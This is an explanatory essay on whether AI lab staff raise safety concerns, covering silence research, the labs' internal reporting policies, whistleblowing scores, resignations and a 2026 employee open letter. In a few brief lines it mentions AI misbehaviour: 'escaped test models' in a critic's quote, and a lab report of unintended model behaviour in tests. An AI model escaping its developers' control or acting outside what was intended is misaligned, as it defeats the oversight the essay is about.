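Rodney Rocha helped lead that assessment. Four days into the flight he had emailed to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and nobody answered, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. After managers refused the images, he drafted another email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and cited NASA's own posters, which told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command and that, having already asked for images, he would defer to management's judgement.

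Rocha's explanation includes both an unspoken rule and a sense of futility. The demand for solid data also did harm, because managers wanted the engineers to show that the images were necessary, but the engineers needed the images to find out how serious the damage was.

The managers don't seem to have been hiding a danger they believed in. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and they had come to see the damage as something to repair after landing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the attitudes of both managers and engineers "clearly overconfident". It also concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had understood the damage early in the flight.

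People remember Columbia because it ended badly. Engineers presumably dropped concerns on other flights that landed safely, and nobody investigated those, so we can't infer from this accident how often silence leads to disaster. But at NASA, an official message encouraging people to speak and staff willing to ask more than once were not enough.

### How much of this applies to AI labs?

No one appears to have published a measurement of psychological safety or silence at an AI lab. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey asked whether staff knew about reporting policies, which is a different question. Any claim about how freely lab employees speak is therefore an inference from studies of nurses, factory workers, business students and others whose work is quite different from theirs.

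Lab researchers have scarce skills, and many have savings, so someone who loses her job can usually afford to look for another. This should make her less afraid of punishment. But the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned punishment less often than labels and damaged relationships, and money does little to protect her from those.

Scarce skills also make it easier to leave, which raises Hirschman's worry again. Several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. An exit like that can do more good than years of complaining if the new company behaves better, but it leaves the old one with fewer critics, so whoever notices the next problem there has fewer allies.

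AI lab staff are also unusually open about the dangers of their own product. So many signed the July 2026 letter calling for a slowdown that an employee who worries about AI is unlikely to think she is the only one. That ought to reduce pluralistic ignorance about AI risk in general, but Judith can infer much less from it about whether her colleagues think this director was wrong to stop this test. She can say at lunch that AI could kill everyone and criticise nobody in particular, but if she asks why the test ended on day four, she is criticising a boss, which is the kind of subject that people in the interviews avoided most.

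Belief in a lab's mission could encourage employees to speak or keep them silent. An employee who thinks her lab is the most responsible one has a strong reason to fix its mistakes, and Hirschman would expect her to voice her concerns before leaving. She may also worry that a public complaint would help a less careful competitor. If so, strong believers would speak up more inside the company and less outside it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

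The small size of the field probably keeps more people silent. Many AI safety researchers know one another, and they move between the labs, the organisations that evaluate them and the funders that support both. A reputation for being difficult can follow someone to her next job. A woman in financial trading told Milliken and colleagues that "in this kind of industry you can get labels very quickly", and AI safety is much smaller than finance. But some people in the field admire those who speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, strangers discussed how to reward him.

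Fear of losing influence may matter most for the people who know most about the risks. Many of them joined a lab to make AI safer, which they can do only while colleagues listen to them. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers, in which a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. A senior safety researcher has some power, which should make it easier to speak, but she could lose it by speaking. Suppose Judith thinks that objecting today would halve her influence over next year's model, which will be more dangerous. She might sensibly wait. But she can make the same argument next year, and may never use the influence she has been saving.

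Together, these differences probably make lab employees more willing than most workers to talk about the risks of AI. They give much less reason to expect an employee to challenge a specific decision by a manager.

A lab could find out why its staff stay silent with little effort, by asking them whether they had held back a safety concern in the past year and, if so, whether they had been afraid or had thought speaking up was pointless. In the Sandoz experiment, an outside firm collected the answers and gave the company only averages for teams with at least five responses. A lab would need a similar arrangement, because employees who are afraid of their employer are unlikely to admit it in a survey their employer can read.

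## What happens to a safety concern raised inside a lab?

Judith has decided to raise her concern about the shortened biology test, but only inside the company. She can raise it informally, by posting in a chat channel, asking at a staff meeting or talking to her team lead, or she can file a report through an internal reporting channel, which starts a procedure. Most concerns at AI labs are probably raised informally. That is quicker, and the people who understand the problem are already in the conversation, but none of them has to answer her.

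### Chat channels, staff meetings and team leads

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described the company in a blog post soon after he left in 2025. He wrote that everything ran on Slack, a workplace chat program, and that he received about ten emails in his time there. He said researchers often started on an idea without asking permission. He also found the company very secretive, with several Slack workspaces open to different people. He thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than outsiders supposed, but focused more on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons than on AI systems that seek power.

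French-Owen built products and left on good terms, so his post is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats unwelcome news about safety, but better evidence of how fast the company was changing. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in the year or so he spent there, which put him in "the top 30% by tenure", as Willison (2025) noted in *Reflections on OpenAI*. At least two-thirds of the staff had arrived after him. Informal routes work best for people who know whom to ask, and most of the staff had had little time to learn that.

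In 2024, an Anthropic employee explained what he would do if he thought the company was breaking its own safety rules. He would post in whichever Slack channel seemed most appropriate, usually one that all staff could read. If the work was compartmentalised and he lacked access to its channel, he would message the team lead. He said colleagues occasionally posted "just wanted to check" questions, and he was very confident that they would welcome more serious reports too. He may be right, but he was extrapolating from minor questions.

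Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that he speaks to the whole company every two weeks and answers staff in his own Slack channel. This gives employees unusually direct access to him, but it would suit a question about company strategy better than Judith's complaint, because she would be accusing her director in front of their colleagues.

In May 2024, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Time reported that August that staff had raised the letter with executives at a company meeting in June. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's cloud customers had to follow its terms of use. Leaders granted none of the letter's requests, and employees told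 Time they had received no meaningful response. Ibrahim's answer was not binding, and in February 2025 Google dropped its published pledge not to pursue AI for weapons and surveillance.

### What Google's moderators remove

Google once had a reputation for letting staff argue about anything on its internal forums. In 2019 it issued community guidelines that discouraged political debates at work and told the people who ran discussion groups to moderate them. In April 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that the workplace was not somewhere to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics", after the company fired staff who had held sit-ins over Project Nimbus.

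Google deleted internal posts by Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned over its military contracts in October 2026. A company with well over 100,000 employees needs some moderation, since people may reasonably not want to read about a war at work. But whether an army should use a lab's model is a question about both politics and the model's risks. Moderators enforcing a rule against politics can therefore remove a warning they would have welcomed under a rule about safety. They would probably leave up Judith's complaint about a test schedule, but they might remove a complaint about who was going to use the model.

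It would help to know whether the moderators also delete posts that defend the contracts. Deleting both kinds of post would keep the argument out of the workplace, but if Google deletes only the criticism, it is taking a side, and employees who agree with the deleted posts may conclude that hardly anyone else does.

### When the safety team is gone

For a concern to be addressed, someone must have the time and expertise to investigate it and the authority to act on it. At a lab, that person is often the head of a safety team, and OpenAI has repeatedly disbanded such teams.

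Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and there was a lot more to do. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company never delivered this and repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

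Leike had about as much internal access as a safety researcher can have. He could raise his concern with the company's leaders as often as he liked, and by his own account he did so until he and they reached a breaking point. A reporting channel would have added little, because the leaders already knew his view and had decided otherwise.

OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups. John Schulman, a cofounder, took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic in August. A junior researcher who had told Leike about a problem in April would have had to explain it again to Schulman in the summer and to somebody else in the autumn. That October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. OpenAI broke up a third group, the Mission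 Alignment team, in February 2026.

A safety researcher who sits with the people building a product hears about a shortened test sooner than one in a separate department, and may have more influence over it. But she reports to a manager whose main job is to launch the product. If Judith's team were split up among product teams, her complaint about the director might have to go through someone who works for him.

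Mrinank Sharma led a research team at Anthropic that worked on safeguards, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He resigned in February 2026 and posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and within the organisation, which he said constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for his work and that he had not been in charge of its safeguards as a whole.

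Sharma's letter did not name a decision he disagreed with or describe a concern that Anthropic had ignored, though many people read it as a warning about the company. He said he was proud of his work on "internal transparency mechanisms" that would help the company live up to its values. A reader can't tell from the letter what those mechanisms were or whether they had failed.

### What OpenAI does with a formal report

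OpenAI published a three-page policy on internal reports, its first, in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, and includes intentional violations of OpenAI's rules on developing and testing AI safely. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in the launch process and failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

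An employee at OpenAI can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal or security teams, the Compliance team, or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The employee gets an update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances.

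OpenAI prefers that staff first raise AI safety concerns through ordinary discussion, though they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may take the matter to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the concern is about a business decision that the appropriate people have already made. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell people who report anonymously when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

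If Judith worked under this policy, the outcome would depend largely on whether the ten-day test plan was a rule. If it was, and the director knowingly broke it, she could report misconduct, and an investigator would read the message that stopped the test on day four. If it wasn't, Compliance might find that the director had the authority to end the test and did so after seeing four days of results, and might close the matter without interviewing anyone. Judith may not know which was the case, so she would do well to report both possibilities.

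OpenAI uses the lighter process because its researchers disagree about risk all the time, and an investigator looking for wrongdoing is badly placed to judge whether six more days of testing would have found anything. The company also reminds staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". But part of Judith's complaint is that the published safety report left out the shortened schedule. The review mainly examines who made the decision and what they knew, so it could miss a decision to mislead the public if the right person made it with all the relevant information.

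OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against staff who go to an outside authority, such as a regulator, the police or Congress, even without warning the company first. Its list of authorities does not include third-party evaluators such as METR. In a separate appendix for the European Union, OpenAI recognises that the law may protect disclosures to the press or civil society in limited circumstances. Outside the EU, this part of the policy does not protect an employee who tells METR more than her job allows. She may even be reported herself, because OpenAI's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels.

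### What Anthropic does with one

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's early assessment, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). An employee with Judith's complaint would have to connect it to a rule in the Responsible Scaling Policy. She might be able to, because Anthropic has said it intends its published risk reports to be "direct, candid, and informative".

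When Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* first came out, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a cofounder. Complaints about him went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. In the version in force in July 2026, Anthropic commits to letting staff take concerns to at least one other executive who does not report to the officer, and to a board member if the complaint is about the officer.

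The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop and release models, and rules on what the policy means. So if an employee thinks a release broke the policy, her report may go by default to the person who approved it. Anthropic limits this problem by giving the board a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate. It also commits to having an outside organisation check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its decisions were good.

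Anthropic has a second arrangement, which doesn't require employees to file anything. It promises to share complete risk reports with at least 200 of its staff, who can object if they think the public version omits something important. If Judith's lab had done this, 200 people might have noticed that the public report left out day four, but only if the complete report mentioned it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
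|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct in general, and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives it | Compliance, or for misconduct also managers, HR, legal and security | The Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive, or a board member |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies through the hotline | Yes, with replies through an outside company's platform |
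| Deadline for a first reply | Two business days for misconduct, none for safety concerns | None, though the company promises to investigate promptly |
| Former staff | Named only in the EU appendix | Protected, according to the company |

### Does anonymity hold, and do former staff count?

OpenAI tells staff that it cannot see technical data that would identify anonymous users of its Integrity Line. Anthropic runs its anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside company. An Anthropic employee who described the system in 2024 said that someone who files a report gets a random password and can use it to log in again to read and answer questions. Anyone with the link can use the platform, so employees can write from their own computers or after leaving the company.

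Even when software hides the name of the person who filed a report, the content may identify them. If five people saw the message that stopped the biology test, the director would have a one in five chance of guessing who complained, or one in two if only Judith and one colleague had seemed unhappy about it. The same Anthropic employee acknowledged that when only one person could have written a report, a company can do little beyond promising not to retaliate. Judith could make herself harder to identify by leaving out details, but an investigator would then have less to work with. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague.

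Former employees are in some ways better placed to report a concern, since the company can no longer fire them. In a Future of Life Institute survey published in late 2025, Anthropic and Google both said that their policies protected former staff from retaliation. OpenAI listed only current employees and contractors as protected, and said that former staff could use some of its reporting channels but could not, for example, talk to their HR representative. OpenAI's 2026 policy applies to employees, agents, interns and others who provide services to the company. A researcher who quit over a safety problem could still write to OpenAI's Integrity Line, but it is unclear what protection the company has promised her if she does.

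### How the Future of Life Institute scores the policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, grades AI companies about twice a year. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it rated whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, each from 0 to 10. It took most of them from international guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some about AI. Its evidence was whatever the companies had published or told it in a survey, and it gave 0 where it had no information. The overall score is the average of five groups of criteria:

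| Group (number of criteria) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage (8) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions (4) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** | **1.0** |

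Alibaba and the French company Mistral each scored 0.5, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. In the previous edition, from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 4.7, OpenAI 4.8, Google 4.9 and Meta 2.2. All four have therefore improved their written policies or disclosed more about them.

The order of the top three means very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that and the institute had previously given it 10. A 10 on that entry would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google.

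Scores on individual criteria are more informative. OpenAI got 2 out of 10 for protecting people who report that a company has deceived evaluators, regulators or the public about risk, or withheld safety results. Anthropic, Google and Meta got 10. This criterion is closest to Judith's complaint about the published safety report. Anthropic got 0 for both acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, while OpenAI got 10 for both. The institute apparently gave OpenAI credit for deadlines that the company promises only for reports of misconduct.

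Google's marks are harder to check because Google relies on internal policies that outsiders can't read. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said employees may take a report higher if it misses a deadline. The institute still gave Google 0 and 2 out of 10 on the two criteria about timing in both editions. In July, it gave Google 9 out of 10 for stating that confidentiality and nondisparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Four months later, the public learned that some DeepMind contracts forbade criticism of Google for life.

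These facts are compatible because a contract can allow employees to report concerns internally and to regulators but forbid them from criticizing the company in a newspaper interview. Google had told the institute that its agreements limited public disclosure, but an employee who saw only the 9 would have misunderstood what she could say.

A company with a good policy score can also have a record of punishing critics. The Future of Life Institute wrote that Meta undermined its reasonable score by enforcing a nondisparagement agreement, a reference to the Sarah Wynn-Williams case. The institute collects evidence about reporting culture separately, and would like to see, among other things, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. It cites no such survey from any of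 the nine companies. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organisations have signed its appeal. When the campaign began, only OpenAI had published its policy, out of the six companies being followed, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post announcing the campaign. Anthropic became the second when it published a partial policy, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral still had not published theirs.

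AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their reporting procedures, because the procedures contain no trade secrets. Employees benefit from being able to read them outside the company. In *AI Companies*, the open letter from AIWI's campaign, an anonymous lab employee describes feeling uncomfortable asking how the procedures work. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if someone attended whistleblowing training. If Judith's lab runs its training this way, attending would reveal to her managers that she had something to report.

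The campaign has also had some effect on the content of policies. AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version fully or partly addressed eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so the campaign was not solely responsible for the changes. The new version still described no way for employees to appeal an outcome and left unclear how independent Compliance was of the company's lawyers and executives. OpenAI also did not explain whether its promise not to retaliate gave anyone enforceable rights beyond those already in law.

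Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, said that one company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter about the campaign, even though AIWI had offered to help the company both before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The letter is not public, and no company appears to have acknowledged sending it.

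### What the staff survey has found so far

In AIWI's earlier interviews and anonymous survey, many lab employees distrusted their company's channels or did not understand them. One respondent expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal, according to AIWI. Employees in the studies of ordinary workplaces had similar fears. But AIWI has not said how many people answered, and employees who distrust their company are probably more likely to reply to a whistleblowing group.

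AIWI has developed a newer survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI does not plan to rank companies. AIWI has promised a report but does not seem to have published one yet.

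AIWI has to persuade frightened people that its survey is anonymous while checking that they work at a lab. It includes questions that only an insider would be likely to answer correctly, and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. On its survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" in one place and says in another that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a careful lab employee would notice the apparent contradiction.

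### Why a low number of reports is ambiguous

Whistleblower lawyers often advise against internal channels. AIWI cites SEC figures in which about 75% of the people who received awards in 2021 had first raised their concerns inside the company, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. The second figure doesn't show how likely retaliation is after an internal report. People who go only to the SEC can often stay unknown to their employers, who can hardly punish people they don't know about. The figures also leave out the many people who reported a problem internally, saw it fixed and never contacted the SEC. An employee would need to know how many people reported internally to judge the risk, and companies rarely publish that number.

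The same gap between what staff notice and what they report makes a low number of hotline reports hard to interpret. Suppose two labs each receive four safety reports in a year, but staff at the first noticed five serious problems and staff at the second noticed 40. Both labs can truthfully announce that they had only four reports, although staff at the second did not report nine in ten of the problems they noticed.

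A high number of internal reports may be a good sign, as with the hospital units whose staff reported more errors. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines, and fewer lawsuits. Well-run companies may be better at encouraging reports, so the study does not prove that the reports prevented the fines. Still, a high published number would reflect less badly on a lab than its public relations team might think.

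A staff survey would be the best way to tell the two labs apart. If each lab asked its staff whether they had seen a serious safety problem in the past year and whether they had reported it, the first would find that employees had reported 80% of the problems and the second 10%. Several people may have seen the same problem, which would complicate the calculation, but a difference that large would still show.

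Other figures would show what happens after a report:

- **How many reports led to a change**, such as a longer test or a delayed launch. Employees who think speaking up is pointless most need to see this number.
- **How many reporters left.** If 20 people filed reports over three years and eight were gone within a year of doing so, when 15% of similar colleagues left in a typical year, the lab lost five more people than expected and should find out why.
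- **What share of reports were anonymous.** A rising share suggests that people are becoming more afraid of giving their names, though it could also mean that more of them have discovered the hotline.

None of the nine companies in the July 2026 index publishes figures like these, and the Future of Life Institute gave all of them 0 for measuring whether their systems work. Publishing such figures is common elsewhere. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens release annual statistics, and AIWI reports that 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study did so.

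Unlike Volkswagen, a lab might receive only four reports in a year, and a table of outcomes could then reveal who made them, or at least tell a director that someone had complained about him. To avoid this, the lab could combine several years of reports, or let an outside reviewer see the details and publish a judgement. Anthropic already prepares quarterly updates for its board and, according to AIWI, has shared some information with METR about the use of its reporting channel. It could publish a yearly count with almost no extra work, but readers would also need a staff survey to know whether a low count was good news.

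## What do current staff say about risk in public?

Outsiders rarely learn what employees report inside a lab, so they have to rely on what staff say openly in research papers, social media posts and open letters. By 2026, hundreds of people at the leading labs had signed a warning that AI might get out of human control. Current employees much more rarely say in public that their own employer handled a particular model or incident badly.

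### What happens to papers before publication

A researcher at a large AI company usually needs approval before publishing a paper. This step, called publication review, helps catch mistakes and keep trade secrets out of print. But reviewers can also hold back a result because it makes the company look bad, and outsiders never see the blocked papers.

In December 2020, three weeks after Google's break with Timnit Gebru, Reuters reported that the company had added an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites like YouTube. A manager told its authors to "take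 great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide the real challenges. Google declined to comment to Reuters. Two months later, it told research staff that it would change how it reviewed papers.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Current and former researchers described a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and said the company had become reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini model look worse than rivals. Google DeepMind said the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

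Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said publishing constraints were one reason he left in October 2024, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. In his farewell post, he said that some constraints were reasonable and that he had helped write OpenAI's policies, but that the constraints had become too much for him. OpenAI wished him well but does not seem to have responded to his complaint about the constraints.

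A year later, WIRED cited four unnamed people who said OpenAI had grown hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, told colleagues in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but should also build solutions, because it was the company putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the economists did rigorous work, including on where AI might cause disruption.

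Nearly all the criticism comes from former employees or people who would not give their names, and nobody outside the companies knows how many papers each one stopped. Competition could believably explain much of what DeepMind did, since a rival could copy a new method, but it is a poor reason to hold back a study of job losses, which would not help anyone build a better model.

Reviewers do allow unfavorable findings to be published. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR judged Anthropic's August 2026 risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. According to the review, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. Anthropic's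 alignment team also lists on its web page, *Alignment*, an October 2026 report describing unintended behavior by the company's model Claude in tests and internal use.

### A resignation, and two colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff did, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

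Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that this might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

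The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026)). Coxon then told a reporter that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Anthropic therefore did not have to claw anything back. On Judith's vesting schedule, leaving two months before vesting would mean resigning in the tenth month and losing all 4,800 shares.

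Coxon had left Anthropic, but Evan Hubinger, who still works there and leads its alignment science team, replied to him publicly, "Jacob is correct here." Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

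Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, called Coxon's thread "very worth reading" and wrote his own, saying he did so in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that companies carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. He added that researchers can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but have no way to align them robustly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

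Hubinger and Marks confirmed Coxon's account of what people at the labs believe and agreed that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Neither repeated Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger said the company was trying its best, which suggests he disagreed with the charge.

There is no public report that Anthropic punished either man. That is only weak evidence that they suffered no consequences, because an employee who loses a promotion or a place in a meeting seldom makes the news. But they had good reason to think speaking was safe. In November 2025, Hubinger, who posts on the forum LessWrong as evhub, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues. In it, he argued that current models were pretty well aligned and said he remained very worried about future ones. He thanked two of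 Anthropic's cofounders, among others, for comments and discussions, so people who could fire him already knew his opinion by September 2026.

The opinion was not extreme among researchers either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something as bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

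Anthropic responded mildly to Coxon. A spokesperson said the company had "always been transparent" that AI would bring enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, and pointed to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The company could agree with Coxon about the danger and still defend its handling of the risks.

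### The July 2026 letter

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that lab employees published on July 28, six weeks before Coxon resigned. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face the week before the letter came out.

The blogger thezvi reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers said that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this was not guaranteed. AI companies believe they may soon automate AI research, and progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow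 down yet.

The letter was hard to dismiss as a staff revolt because senior leaders signed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (Allwork.Space, 2026).

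*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list posted on the day of publication, has 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, with a few from smaller companies. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. thezvi quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The staff numbers include salespeople and other non-researchers, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

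About 24% of the signers (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, which is a lot for a letter that two of the employers endorsed. Some people may have signed before they knew their bosses would endorse it, and others may have worried about strangers online, a future employer or their visa. Signing does not seem to have been dangerous in itself. OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang about two months after they signed, but more than 300 of their colleagues also signed, and no wider round of dismissals seems to have followed.

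The total number of signers overstates how much they agreed about slowing AI development. Seventy of them left public comments, including Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to pace AI without proper care could do more harm than good, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Marks later wrote that many lab employees "desperately want to slow down" and that this was the intent of the letter. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

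thezvi considers this vagueness a strength. Someone could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come and without endorsing any particular account of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the letter "softpedaling". He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean today's escaped test models or the end of humanity, and suspected that readers would think of the first while many signers meant the second.

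### How the same opinions can produce ten signatures or a thousand

The number of signatures can be a very poor measure of how many people agree, for a reason the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978. In his model, each person joins a collective action only after seeing a certain number of others do so, which he called the person's threshold. Someone with a threshold of zero will go first, while someone with a threshold of 200 waits until 200 others have joined.

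Imagine 1,000 lab employees who all agree with a letter equally strongly and differ only in their thresholds:

| Employees in the group | Names they need to see first | Total once they have signed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Ten people sign the letter without waiting for anyone else. Another 40 sign once there are 10 names, 150 more sign once there are 50, and the remaining 800 sign once there are 200. The letter ends up with 1,000 signatures.

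Now suppose the group of 40 is slightly more nervous and needs to see 11 names instead of ten. The first ten people sign and nobody follows. A reporter would conclude that 1% of staff share the concern, although all 1,000 still do. The same thing would happen if one of the first ten were on holiday that week.

The economist Timur Kuran argued that nobody sees this coming because people who fear disapproval hide what they think, as Judith and her colleagues did in the meeting about the biology test. He called this behavior preference falsification and used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

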